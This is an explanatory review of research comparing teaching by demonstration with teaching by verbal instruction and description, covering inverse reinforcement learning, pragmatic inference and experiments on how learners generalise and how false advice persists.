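# Teaching by telling and teaching by showing: which conveys more about what is valuable

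## What do showing and telling mean here, and how is informativeness measured?

People teach in two broad ways, by acting while a learner watches or by putting what they know into words. Psychologists have mostly studied each way separately. More recently, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers have compared the two directly, using the same lesson and the same final test.

A chess player can teach a friend how the rook moves by dragging one along a row and then along a column, or by saying "rooks move along rows and columns". *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce its comparison of showing and telling. A friend who is shown the moves still has to work out whether the rule covers every rook or just that one, and any distance or just the distance moved. Being told the rule avoids this work but requires the friend to know what "rook",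 "row" and "column" mean.

Most of the experiments concern which things are good and which are bad, a narrower kind of knowledge than chess. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an earlier study with nearly the same title, uses a typical set-up. A learner has eight seconds to steer a small robot around a screen and pick up coloured shapes. Each shape is worth positive or negative points, which the teacher can see and the learner can't. After each round the teacher teaches, either by playing the same level while the learner watches or by sending chat messages.

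Four kinds of teaching recur in this work. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several of them with a guide who knows which mushrooms are worth picking and a tourist who doesn't. A *demonstration* is an action that someone performs so that a learner can see what to do or infer what is valuable, as when the guide picks the spotted red mushroom while the tourist watches. An *instruction* is an utterance that names an action to take, such as "Take the spotted red one." A *description* is an utterance that states how much a feature is worth, such as "Spots are worth +1." A feature is a property, such as colour or shape, on which an object's value can depend. *Evaluative feedback* is praise or criticism of what the learner has just done, such as "Not a good move," a chat message that Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) collected from pairs of players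 for *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*.

Instructions are hard to classify as showing or telling because they consist of words but, like demonstrations, single out one action. A result about "language" may therefore be a result about descriptions only, so it helps to check whether the teachers in a given experiment could use descriptions, instructions, or both.

### Value as a sum of features

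A *reward function* is a rule that gives every action or object a value. In most of these studies it is a weighted sum of features:

R(a) = w·φ(a)

Here φ(a) is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the object or action *a* has, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. For example, if being pink is worth 2 and being circular is worth −1, then a pink circle is worth 2 − 1 = 1, a pink square 2, a blue circle −1 and a blue square 0. A learner who knows the two weights can work out the value of all four objects, including any that the teacher never touched or mentioned.

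The formula assumes that the values of features add up. If pink circles are valuable but pink squares and blue circles are worthless, no pair of weights for pink and circle can represent that. The usual fix is to treat the combination as a separate feature. To estimate what the players in the 2020 robot game had learned, Sumers and colleagues used 19 features: four colours, three shapes and all twelve colour-shape pairs.

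### From actions back to values

A learner who watches a demonstration has to do this arithmetic backwards. In machine learning, this task is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal. It is "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. The central difficulty is that more than one reward function, and often many, can fit the same behaviour.

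Suppose the screen shows a pink circle, a pink square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the teacher takes the pink circle. The teacher may value pink, or circles, or both. The table gives the value of each object in each case.

| What the teacher values | Pink circle | Pink square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink only (weights 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Circles only (weights 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
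| Both (weights 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pink circle is a best choice in every row, so how much the learner should conclude from it depends on what "roughly optimal" means. A common definition makes the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this definition to many kinds of human feedback. In the model's simplest setting, a teacher who values only pink takes the pink circle 44% of the time, since the pink square is just as good. A teacher who values only circles also takes it 44% of the time, and one who values both takes it 53% of the time. A learner who initially considered the three rows equally likely would now give them probabilities of 31%, 31% and 38%, so the demonstration does little to distinguish them. It is stronger evidence against a dislike of pink, since a teacher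 with a weight of −2 on pink and 0 on circles would take the pink circle only about 6% of the time.

More demonstrations help, especially if the choices vary. A teacher who later takes a pink square and leaves a blue circle mostly rules out the second row. But no number of demonstrations removes all the ambiguity, because a perfect chooser would make exactly the same choices if every weight were doubled. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward function stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that when agents choose with some randomness, an observer can narrow the reward function down by watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about the future.

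This ambiguity matters because the surviving reward functions can lead to different behaviour later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes families of reward functions that produce identical behaviour in the environment where the observer watched, but different behaviour when the consequences of actions change.

Words can be ambiguous too. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a person and a laptop. From one demonstrated path, the robot could infer that it should stay close to the person, stay away from the laptop, or both. If the user only says "Stay away", the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid. Together, the path and the words most likely mean that the robot should avoid the laptop.

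### What a listener adds to the words

How much a sentence conveys also depends on how the learner interprets it. Researchers usually model two types of learner. A *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of an utterance. A *pragmatic listener* also reasons about why the speaker chose that utterance over others.

The standard illustration is "Alex ate some of the cookies". Strictly, this is true even if Alex ate all of them, yet most people take it to mean that a few are left. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the case with four cookies:

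1. The literal listener hears "some", excludes zero, and gives one, two, three and four cookies a probability of 0.25 each.
2. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to the truth. If Alex ate all four, "all" would get the listener there with certainty and "some" only with probability 0.25. The model speaker therefore says "all" four times as often, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true option on the list.
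3. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and weighs each possibility by how likely the speaker was to say it: 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The probability that Alex ate all four drops from 1/4 to 1/16.

People do seem to reason roughly this way. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) told participants that Laura had received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. Laura reported that some of them did, and participants divided $100 in bets over how many letters held a cheque. When Laura had looked at all three, they bet less on three than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, that difference disappeared, at least among participants who accepted that she didn't know the full count. This suggests that participants considered what Laura had seen, rather than always reading "some" as "some but not all".

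The teaching studies use the same two listeners, literal and pragmatic. In the mushroom model of Sumers and colleagues, a literal listener who hears an instruction follows it if the named mushroom is there and picks at random if it isn't. On hearing a description, the literal listener discards every reward function that contradicts it. The pragmatic listener infers more in both cases. From an instruction, it infers which weights would have made that instruction the helpful one to give. From a description, it can also learn about features the guide did not mention, since a helpful guide would have picked the most useful thing to say. These extra inferences depend on understanding the speaker correctly. If the guide did not choose words the way the listener assumes, the listener will be wrong, possibly with great confidence.

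Demonstrations allow a similar inference, because people act differently when they know they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues found this in *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper.

### Five meanings of "more informative"

Studies that compare showing with telling use at least five measures, and a method can win on one and lose on another.

The most abstract measure is the number of hypotheses that a signal rules out. If each weight in the pink and circular example can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the range that the mushroom study uses, there are 25 possible reward functions. When a perfect chooser takes the pink circle with all four objects on offer, nine remain possible, because neither weight can be negative. The sentence "pink is worth 2" leaves five, so telling is slightly more informative here. But if the learner may assume that the teacher had a single favourite, with no ties,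 the demonstration leaves four and is more informative than the sentence. If the only alternative was a blue square, the demonstration leaves 15 with ties allowed. What a demonstration rules out therefore depends on what the teacher passed over. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about robots. When a person picks the better of two paths, the answer cuts the set of possible reward functions in half. A full demonstration can leave fewer, because the person has in effect preferred it to every other available path.

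Human learners don't have an explicit list of 25 hypotheses in their heads, so experimenters need something they can observe. One option is a concept test. Sumers and colleagues ended their 2023 experiments by asking learners whether each of the eight possible objects (two colours, two shapes, solid or hollow) was worth +1 or −1, or whether they didn't know. The number of correct answers measures *transmission fidelity*, meaning how much of the teacher's concept the learner holds afterwards. The test gets close to what the learner believes and doesn't depend on skill with the arrow keys, but it counts every object equally, whether or not knowing its value would have earned the learner anything.

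Points earned in the task, by contrast, measure how useful people's knowledge was, but they can hide large differences in what people learned. In the 2020 robot game, pairs who used chat averaged 100 points and pairs who used demonstrations averaged 98 when the teacher could see the same colours and shapes as the learner. (Solo players who saw the point values directly averaged 168, and solo players with no teacher averaged 59.) Although the chat and demonstration scores were similar, the feature weights that Sumers and colleagues estimated from learners' choices in the last three rounds showed that the two groups had learned different things. Chat learners put a suitably high weight on the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, while demonstration learners relied more on the broader rule that circles are good.

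A learner's total score over a session also reflects how fast they learned, which a test at the end does not measure. The second of the 2023 experiments included teachers who had to use language but could see only where the good and bad objects were, not their colours or shapes. For the easiest concept, their learners did well on the final test, as did learners in every other group. But they learned the concept later than learners who had watched demonstrations, so their total scores were lower.

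In the mushroom study there are nine kinds of mushroom and each patch holds three, so there are 84 possible patches. Sumers and colleagues compute the reward a listener gets after hearing an utterance in the current patch, and separately the average reward across patches the speaker hasn't seen. In their simulations, instructions do best in the current patch, reaching the highest possible average reward. Descriptions do better across unseen patches, because "take the spotted red one" doesn't help a literal listener in a patch without one. Which measure matters more depends on the horizon, the number of choices the learner will make after hearing the utterance.

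The last measure is time or effort, which has to be measured separately for teacher and learner. When the 2023 participants rated how hard the game was at the middle level of complexity, demonstrators found it easy and the people watching them found it hard. With language, both teachers and learners found it easy when the teacher could see colours and shapes, and hard when the teacher couldn't. Sumers and colleagues conclude that demonstration puts the mental work on the learner. Time is harder to compare because the experiments generally count rounds of teaching, not minutes. In the 2020 game, demonstrators had the same eight seconds as learners, while teachers using chat had no limit on messages or time.

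## When does telling beat showing, and why?

Telling beats showing most clearly when a lesson depends on a combination of features and the teacher and learner both have words for those features. For very simple lessons, the two methods work almost equally well. The main evidence is a pair of experiments that Sumers and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers varied how complicated the lesson was in the first experiment and how much the teacher could see in the second.

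The set-up is a tidier version of the 2020 robot game, with the same eight seconds of play and the same two ways of teaching, by chat or by replaying the level. Each screen holds twenty objects, five in each corner, each worth +1 or −1. Objects are pink or blue, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, which makes eight types. There are ten rounds, each starting with 30 seconds for the learner to study the screen, and then the concept test. Sumers and colleagues preregistered their sample size and analyses, and 208 pairs finished all ten rounds of Experiment 1. Each pair kept to one teaching method and one concept throughout.

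### Three levels of complexity

*Concept complexity* is the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula that picks out the good objects. "Filled" has complexity 1. "Filled and pink, or hollow and blue" has complexity 4. Sumers and colleagues took three types of concept from a classification that the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. The table gives an example of each.

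| Level | Shepard type | Complexity | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | I | 1 | Filled objects are good |
| Intermediate | II | 4 | Filled pink and hollow blue objects are good |
| High | III | 6 | Hollow pink objects and filled triangles are good |

At every level, four of the eight types are good, so a guesser would do equally well on all three. The levels differ in how the good types are arranged. At the low level, one feature determines which types are good. At the intermediate level, no single feature helps, since half of the filled objects are good and so are half of the pink ones. At the high level, all three features matter.

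The 6 comes from a table that the psychologist Jacob Feldman published in 2000. It is too high by the definition above, because "hollow and pink, or filled and triangular" describes a concept of this type in only four terms. The ranking is sound, because people learning these concepts on their own find them harder in that order, but the exact distances between the levels don't mean much.

### The advantage of language grows with complexity

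Learners who received chat messages got more of the final test right than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap widened as the concept got harder. Sumers and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a correct answer. The coefficients were .38 for language over demonstration, −.29 for each unit of complexity and .11 for the interaction between the two (all p < .001).

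These coefficients become easier to picture as odds. The regression counts language as +1 and demonstration as −1, so the distance between the two methods is twice the coefficient. It also measures complexity from its mean of 3.67. The advantage of language, in log odds, is therefore:

2 × [0.38 + 0.11 × (complexity − 3.67)]

For the low-complexity concept this comes to 0.17, so the odds of a correct answer are about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration. They are about 2.3 times as high at the intermediate level and about 3.6 times as high at the high level. At the intermediate level, if demonstration learners got 60% of the answers right, language learners would get about 78%. These values lie on a fitted line, so the real averages will differ somewhat, but the two methods nearly tie on the easy concept and language does much better on the hard ones.

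Complexity also made teaching by language less effective. On the same fitted line, each extra unit of complexity cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 16% with language and 33% with demonstration.

Some of the loss with language may have come from teachers who never worked out the rule. Teachers saw the value of each object on their screen, so they had to work out a rule before they could state it. Demonstrators could collect the good objects without knowing the rule.

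*The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) tested teachers as well as learners. Each teacher learned a rule for sorting invented creatures by clicking through 50 labelled pictures, explained it to a student in an online chat, and then sorted 50 new creatures. The student, who had seen none of the labelled pictures, sorted the same 50. The rules ranged from a single feature to nested combinations of "and" and "or".

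On average, students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. Students did worse on the concepts their teachers did worse on, with a correlation of .88 across the 50 concepts. They also tended to repeat their own teacher's mistakes. They disagreed with that teacher on about 11 of the 50 creatures, compared with 13.5 when Chopra and colleagues paired them at random with another teacher of the same concept. So teachers passed on most of what they believed through language, including their errors. If the robot game worked the same way, much of the decline with complexity happened before the teacher typed anything.

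Chopra and colleagues had no demonstration condition, so we can't tell from their result how well showing would have worked. But it does bear on one limit of the 2023 experiments, where messages went only from teacher to learner. In Chopra and colleagues' two-way chats, teachers volunteered information about the concept in 1,012 messages, which led to another 1,751 in which the pair followed it up. Learners in the robot game couldn't ask what a message meant. This probably made language less effective, although being able to ask questions might have helped the people watching demonstrations just as much.

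### What a sentence can settle that three objects can't

Counting the possibilities shows where the advantage on harder concepts could come from. With eight types of object, each either good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign values. Suppose the true rule is the intermediate one from the table above. One teacher in the experiment described such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

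A learner who makes the small pragmatic inference that the phrase lists everything good can determine all eight values, which leaves one possibility out of 256. A strictly literal listener would learn only that the four named types are good, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for the other four.

Suppose a demonstrator collects a filled pink square and a filled pink triangle and clearly avoids a hollow pink square. The learner now knows the value of three types, but each of the other five could be good or bad, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. To play the next round, the learner has to guess the rest, and the simplest rule that fits all three observations is "filled is good".

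| Object | True value | What the demonstration reveals | Value if "filled is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled pink square | Good | Good | Good |
| Filled pink triangle | Good | Good | Good |
| Hollow pink square | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Hollow pink triangle | Bad | Nothing | Bad |
| Filled blue square | Bad | Nothing | Good (wrong) |
| Filled blue triangle | Bad | Nothing | Good (wrong) |
| Hollow blue square | Good | Nothing | Bad (wrong) |
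| Hollow blue triangle | Good | Nothing | Bad (wrong) |

The guess agrees with everything the learner saw, but it is wrong on four of the eight types, which is no better than chance.

The learner is closer to the truth than one would guess from the number 32. There are six possible rules at the low level (one for each colour, shape and fill) and six at the intermediate level. Only two of those twelve, "filled is good" and the true rule, fit the demonstration. A single blue object of any kind would tell them apart. But a learner who prefers short rules has no reason to wait for one and will choose "filled is good", which is wrong.

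### Rules that are too simple

Demonstration learners in Experiment 1 seemed to make this kind of mistake. Sumers and colleagues compared the complexity of the concept described by each learner's final test answers with the complexity of the true concept. Learners in both groups oversimplified concepts at the highest level of complexity, but mainly the demonstration learners oversimplified those at the intermediate level.

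The statistical support for a difference between the two methods is limited. The coefficient was .24 (p = .045) after controlling for the true complexity, and Sumers and colleagues call the effect weak. The results are good evidence that simplification happens, but much weaker evidence of how much more of it demonstration causes.

Teachers may also have simplified on purpose. A teacher whose partner earns points for collecting good objects may settle for a rule that is good enough, and Sumers and colleagues mention one who began with a simplified version of the concept. How well this works depends on the concept. For the high-complexity rule in the first table, "triangles are good" is right for six of the eight types, so it is sensible to teach when time is short. For the intermediate rule, every one-feature shortcut is right for only four. A teacher could still get six right by teaching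 half of the rule, that filled pink objects are good, and leaving out the hollow blue ones. Deliberate simplification could therefore explain some of the errors at both levels. It can't easily explain a learner who is taught an intermediate concept and ends up believing that everything filled is good, because no teacher would gain anything by teaching that.

The design can't fully separate what teachers chose to leave out from what learners missed. Sumers and colleagues accept this and describe their results as differences between pairs of people, not between learners.

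### Hiding the features from the teacher

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did well because teachers could name features directly. The word "pink" covers every pink object, including ones that haven't appeared yet, while a demonstrator can only touch particular objects.

Experiment 2 tested this idea by hiding the objects' features from the teacher in half of the conditions. These teachers saw where every object was and whether it was good or bad, but not its colour, shape or fill. Teachers in the other conditions had the same screen as before, and the learner's screen did not change in any condition. Sumers and colleagues dropped the hardest concept and kept the low and intermediate ones. A total of 284 pairs finished the experiment.

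Hiding the features from the teacher made teaching by language much less effective but had little effect on demonstration. The interaction between teaching method and what the teacher could see had a coefficient of .34 (p < .001). With each factor coded as +1 or −1, this means hiding the features cut the odds ratio between language and demonstration to about a quarter. Total scores showed a similar interaction.

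The chat logs make the reason fairly clear. Teachers who could see the features mostly wrote about colour, shape and fill. Those who could not had to describe places and actions, with messages such as "first 3 positive" or "top left the top 2 are negative". Such messages work as pointing, because the learner has to find the objects, see what they have in common and infer a rule, much as if the teacher had moved towards those objects on the screen.

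Pointing out objects in words can, in principle, convey more than a demonstration, because the teacher can label bad objects as well as good ones. One teacher stated the value of every object on every screen, but most people found this too laborious. Teachers who couldn't see the features wrote more than those who could, but their learners understood less.

Demonstrators did not have this trouble, because a good path depends only on where the valuable objects are. A demonstrator can therefore give the learner evidence about colour without seeing it. Sumers and colleagues had also found in the 2020 game that demonstration was more robust than language when teacher and learner saw different things. The learner still had to work out what the path meant, whether or not the demonstrator could see the features.

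Sumers and colleagues considered two less interesting explanations for the sharp drop in language's effectiveness. The first was that teachers misunderstood the task. Some seem to have done so, since in the logs a few didn't grasp that the learner's view differed from theirs, and others sent encouragement instead of teaching. Removing those pairs didn't change the results. The second was that scattered objects are unusually hard to describe by position, which would make the test unfair to language. A follow-up with a more orderly layout produced the same findings, so an awkward layout is unlikely to be the full explanation.

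### Knowing the rule and having words for it

A harder problem with the test is that Experiment 2 took away words and knowledge at once. A teacher who can't see colours, shapes or fills has no way to mention them, but also no way of knowing the rule. The experiment shows that teaching through language requires a teacher who has access to the relevant features, but leaves open how much of the damage came from missing words and how much from missing knowledge. Separating the two would require studying teachers who know the rule but have no good words for it.

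Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, came close to doing this. They asked 58 students to sort striped discs into categories A and B. The discs varied in how thick their stripes were and how far they tilted. Each student sorted 600 discs and found out after each one whether they were right. Half of the groups were also told the best strategy before they began and reminded of it after every mistake.

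Some students faced a rule that was easy to put into words: "Respond A if the lines are thick and tilted; otherwise respond B." Others faced a rule that depended on comparing the two properties, and the best way to word it was to respond A "if the lines are more thick than tilted". The second rule is just as simple mathematically (y > x, where y is tilt and x is the number that codes stripe width), but people have no ordinary way to compare a thickness with an angle.

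The table gives the accuracy of each group over the last 50 discs.

| Rule | With the strategy stated | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 82% | 65% |
| More thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

Stating the strategy helped a lot with the rule that people could put into words but didn't help with the other. By the end, 13 of the 14 students who had heard the "thick and tilted" rule were sorting by a rule of that form, compared with 3 of the 13 who hadn't. The experimenters knew both rules exactly, so ignorance on their part can't explain why stating the second one didn't help. This result supports the idea that telling works through concepts that both people already have, and suggests that a short formula isn't enough if nobody can think in its terms.

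Each group had only 13 to 16 students because the pandemic stopped data collection early. This matters little for the easily stated rule, where the effect was large. The absence of an effect on the other rule is less certain, and a better-worded instruction might have helped. Rosedahl and colleagues also compared instruction plus practice with practice alone, so the students without instruction learned from labelled examples, not from a person demonstrating.

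Chopra and colleagues saw a similar but looser pattern. Most of their teachers used the obvious word for a feature, such as "wings" or "thorns". In the concepts where students fell furthest behind their teachers, a few teachers had described the feature indirectly, such as one who said a wingless bug was "like a worm". Chopra and colleagues point out that those teachers may have been confused, which could explain both the odd wording and the poor learning. Because experiments with people can't remove shared words altogether, some researchers have turned to simulated agents that start with no language.

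All of this limits how far the 2023 result generalizes. Sumers and colleagues taught Boolean concepts (rules that combine yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not"), and every feature had a common English name, so the conditions were close to ideal for language. They note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport still demonstrate a great deal, although those fields have large vocabularies.

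### Did showing get a fair chance?

The comparison also depends on how good the demonstrations were. Most people in Experiment 2 taught by playing well, and 1,078 of the 1,430 demonstrations (75%) reached the highest score possible on their screen. On the second screen, for instance, most demonstrators collected five good objects in the bottom right corner and then headed for the next best corner.

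The highest-scoring demonstration isn't always the most informative one. In the counting example, a demonstrator could have ruled out "filled is good" by going out of the way to collect one hollow blue square, perhaps losing a point or two. Ho and colleagues found that people do make such adjustments when they mean to teach, but the robot game may have discouraged them because eight seconds leaves little time for detours. Some teachers may also have chosen the more informative of two equally high-scoring paths, which a count of top scores wouldn't reveal. Either way, the experiments measured the demonstrations people gave under those rules, and more informative ones were possible.

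People who can design their own examples seem to choose them with some care. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to make necklaces that would teach a learner certain bead patterns. The teachers' necklaces were simpler than necklaces picked at random from all those containing the patterns. A model of a teacher who prefers examples with few alternative readings also favoured simpler necklaces, and in a second experiment with 295 people the simpler examples were beneficial. Demonstrators in the robot game couldn't design their examples in this way, because the available objects and their positions were already set on the screen.

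A fairer comparison would let teachers make their own examples. Moskvichev (2022), in *Language-Based Learning*, describes three experiments that did this, carried out with Roman Tikhonov and Mark Steyvers. The teachers first learned to tell apart two types of cartoon fish, which differed, for example, in how wide the mouth was open or how tall a fin was. Teachers who reached 85% accuracy then prepared three lessons: one in words, one with labelled fish that they drew by moving sliders, and one that combined both. Each student received only one lesson.

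When lessons could be any length, words and examples did about equally well, and lessons that combined them did best. In the second experiment, which had 113 teachers and 316 students, the regression coefficients relative to the combined lessons were −.48 for words alone and −.55 for examples alone, both statistically significant. Teachers put more material into the combined lessons, which might account for their success, but Moskvichev thinks this is unlikely because longer lessons didn't generally lead to better learning.

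The tie between words and examples is consistent with the robot game, which also produced something close to a tie on single-feature rules. Nearly all of the fish rules were of this kind. Moskvichev's first experiment did include rules with two features, but the data were too unstable to establish whether these rules hurt teaching by example more than teaching by words. Examples may have held up better with fish than with coloured shapes because the rules were easier, or because the teachers could choose and label exactly the examples they wanted. These experiments don't separate the two explanations, but they do give a reason not to read the 2023 result as a general weakness of examples.

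A difference did appear when Moskvichev limited lessons to ten words or two examples. The limit was harsher on words, since two examples were normal in the easiest condition of the earlier experiments, while ten words were unusually few. Students then fell into two groups, those who had understood the lesson and those who were guessing. When the fish also varied in irrelevant ways, lessons by example appeared more likely to fail completely, while lessons in words showed no clear change.

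We would expect this if a sentence can direct the learner's attention to the right feature. "Look at the mouth" rules out the fins, whereas two example fish with different mouths may also have different fins, leaving the learner unsure which matters. The evidence is only suggestive, though. The estimated effect of the extra features on the chance of success ran from −.61 to +.01 for examples and from −.40 to +.21 for words, so the ranges overlap heavily. Moskvichev had also expected examples to do better than words when the two types of fish looked nearly alike, but none of the three experiments showed this.

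## How do learners generalise from words and from demonstrations?

Learners who understand a lesson still have to apply it to objects the teacher never touched or mentioned. In the 2020 robot game, learners tended to learn a broader rule from demonstrations than from chat messages.

In that game, circles were worth positive points, triangles nothing and squares negative points. Colour determined how many points an object gained or lost a player, and values ranged from −10 to 10. A pink circle was worth 8 to 10 points, a white circle less and a cyan circle least. (For half of the players, yellow replaced pink.) The twenty objects on each screen were grouped in four clusters, and a player had time to visit only one cluster.

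Sumers and colleagues analysed the results of 164 pairs and 111 solo players. Teachers with "full" sight saw the learner's screen next to their own. Teachers with "partial" sight saw the point values but not the colours and shapes.

| Group | Pairs or players | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, full sight | 42 | 100 |
| Chat, partial sight | 39 | 59 |
| Demonstration, full sight | 36 | 98 |
| Demonstration, partial sight | 47 | 105 |
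| Solo, sees colours and shapes only | 55 | 59 |
| Solo, sees point values | 56 | 168 |

Partial sight lowered the chat pairs' scores by 41 points, while the demonstration pairs scored 7 points higher with it. The 48-point difference between these changes was statistically significant (p < .01). Learners who chatted with a teacher with partial sight scored the same, on average, as people with no teacher.

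The messages help to explain this. Words for shapes or colours made up about 24% of the words typed by teachers with full sight, compared with 2% for teachers with partial sight. Teachers with partial sight wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which is of little use on the next screen, where the objects have moved. The same pattern later appeared in the 2023 experiment that hid features from teachers.

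### Working out what each learner valued

Sumers and colleagues estimated each learner's feature weights from the choices that the learner made in the last three rounds. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to the learner instead of the teacher. It works as follows:

1. An object's value U is the sum of the learner's weights for whichever of the 19 features it has. For a pink circle, these are the weights on "pink", "circle" and "pink circle".
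2. A learner who has reached a cluster picks up each object with probability e^U / (1 + e^U). That is 50% for an object with a value of 0, 73% for a value of 1 and 88% for a value of 2.
3. The value of a cluster is the sum, over its objects, of each object's value times the probability of picking it up.
4. The probability of heading for a cluster is proportional to the exponential of the cluster's value.
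5. Multiplying the probabilities of all the learner's choices gives a measure of how well a set of weights explains them.
6. A prior then penalises large weights. Each weight θ multiplies the total by ½e^(−|θ|), and a computer searches for the set of weights with the highest result.

A learner with a weight of 1 on "circle", 1 on "pink circle" and 0 on everything else would value a cluster of one pink circle and two white circles at 2 × 0.88 + 2 × 0.73 = 3.22, and a cluster of three white circles at 2.19. Given the choice, the learner would head for the first cluster about 74% of the time.

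The prior reflects an assumption that people use only a few features. Suppose a learner collects pink, white and cyan circles and nothing else. A single weight of 2 on "circle" would explain this, but so would a weight of 2 on each of the three combinations of colour and circle. The prior penalises the single weight by a factor of e^(−2) and the three weights together by e^(−6), which makes the simpler explanation about 55 times more probable.

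The estimates for any one person are unreliable because three rounds with one cluster each give only about 15 decisions to pick up or avoid an object and three choices of cluster from which to estimate 19 weights. Averages over about 40 learners are more reliable. Every group had the same prior, so the prior alone is unlikely to have produced the differences between groups.

Demonstration learners put more weight on "circle" than chat learners did (a difference of 0.37, p < .01), although no group gave it enough weight. Only chat learners whose teachers had full sight put a suitable weight on "pink circle". Teachers' partial sight lowered that weight by about 0.65 with chat and about 0.07 with demonstration, based on the regression coefficients. Learners in every group also slightly preferred pink in general, which was a mistake because pink triangles are worthless.

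### The price of precision

Demonstrations probably led to the broad rule because most demonstrators played for the highest score, which meant collecting every circle in the cluster they had chosen. A learner who watches someone collect three circles and score 18 can tell that circles are good, but may not notice that two of them were worth 8 and the other 2. Teachers could have collected a single object to reveal its value without penalty, because their own scores didn't count. Sumers and colleagues looked for such strategies in the lower-scoring demonstrations and found no clear ones.

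Teachers have more control over how broadly a lesson applies when they use words than when they demonstrate. Sumers and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between robustness and precision. Demonstrations convey the general outline of what is valuable even if the teacher can't see what the learner sees. Language conveys finer distinctions, but only when the teacher and learner share a view of the relevant features.

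Precise teaching can also leave a lot out. Many chat teachers with full sight wrote about pink circles straight away but only later, if at all, mentioned that triangles were worthless.

Two made-up screens show how this could cancel the benefit of precision. In both, pink circles are worth 8 points, white circles 4 and white squares −4. The first screen has a cluster of two pink circles and a cluster of three white circles. A learner who knows only that pink circles are good will earn 16 points, while one who knows only that circles are good will probably choose the larger cluster and earn 12. The second screen has a cluster of three white circles and a cluster of three white squares. The learner with the broad rule earns 12 again. The learner with the precise rule has no reason to prefer either cluster and will earn 0 on average if they pick up whatever they find. A learner who assumes that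 the teacher mentioned everything worth having would leave the white circles behind even after reaching them.

Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then adding specific corrections in words. No group in the game received both, so this remains a proposal.

### When the teacher is wrong

The teachers in the robot game were trying to help. If a teacher says something false, the learner's own experience will eventually contradict it, and the question is how quickly the learner stops believing it.

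In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose repeatedly between options that paid off with different probabilities, after falsely telling each person that one option was the most, or the least, likely to pay off. People kept choosing in line with the false statement even though their experience contradicted it.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed data from 103 adults. The task used six Japanese characters in three fixed pairs, and one character in each pair was correct more often than the other. Before starting, participants saw one of the worse characters on screen with the words "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." They then saw each pair 80 times and got feedback after each choice.

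Converted to percentages, the regression results imply that a typical participant chose the better character about 43% of the time in the pair with the false advice. In a pair with the same chances of reward and no advice, the figure was about 66%. Participants did improve as training went on, but the advice still had a hold on them at the end. In a final test without feedback, they chose between the recommended character and one that had paid off equally rarely. The odds of choosing the recommended one were 4.86 to 1, or about 83%. (Tardiff and colleagues also applied a weak electrical current to the scalps of about two-thirds of the participants, which had only a small effect, early in training.)

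Researchers disagree about the stage at which advice affects learners' choices. In a standard model of learning from reward, the learner raises the estimated value Q of an option after a reward and lowers it after a failure. Doll and colleagues found the best fit with a model in which advice distorts this process, so that rewards from the recommended option count for more and failures for less.

Suppose the learner multiplies upward adjustments by b and divides downward ones by b. For an option that pays off with probability p, the estimate settles where the two balance:

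p × b × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × Q / b

If the option pays off 30% of the time, an undistorted learner (b = 1) ends up estimating 0.30. With b = 2 the estimate is 0.63, and with b = 3 it is 0.79. The learner with b = 3 would keep preferring this option to one that pays off 70% of the time, however much they practised.

Tardiff and colleagues got a better fit with a model in which the learner estimates the values normally but gives the recommended option a fixed bonus when choosing. A learner who has accurate values could correct a mistake as soon as the teacher withdraws the advice, but one whose values were distorted would have to learn them again.

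Instructions can fail to control behaviour as well as control it too much. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) reports that people kept learning from the locations of options even though location had no bearing on reward and the instructions had explained the task. In one experiment, 158 people did 200 trials a day for three days, and the habit persisted. This fits the idea that people keep learning from reward regardless of what they have been told.

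Correct instructions may have little long-term effect. In two experiments on fast responses, *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions* (2024) found that telling people the correct responses had no effect on their eventual speed. It gave them a head start in the first experiment but not in the second.

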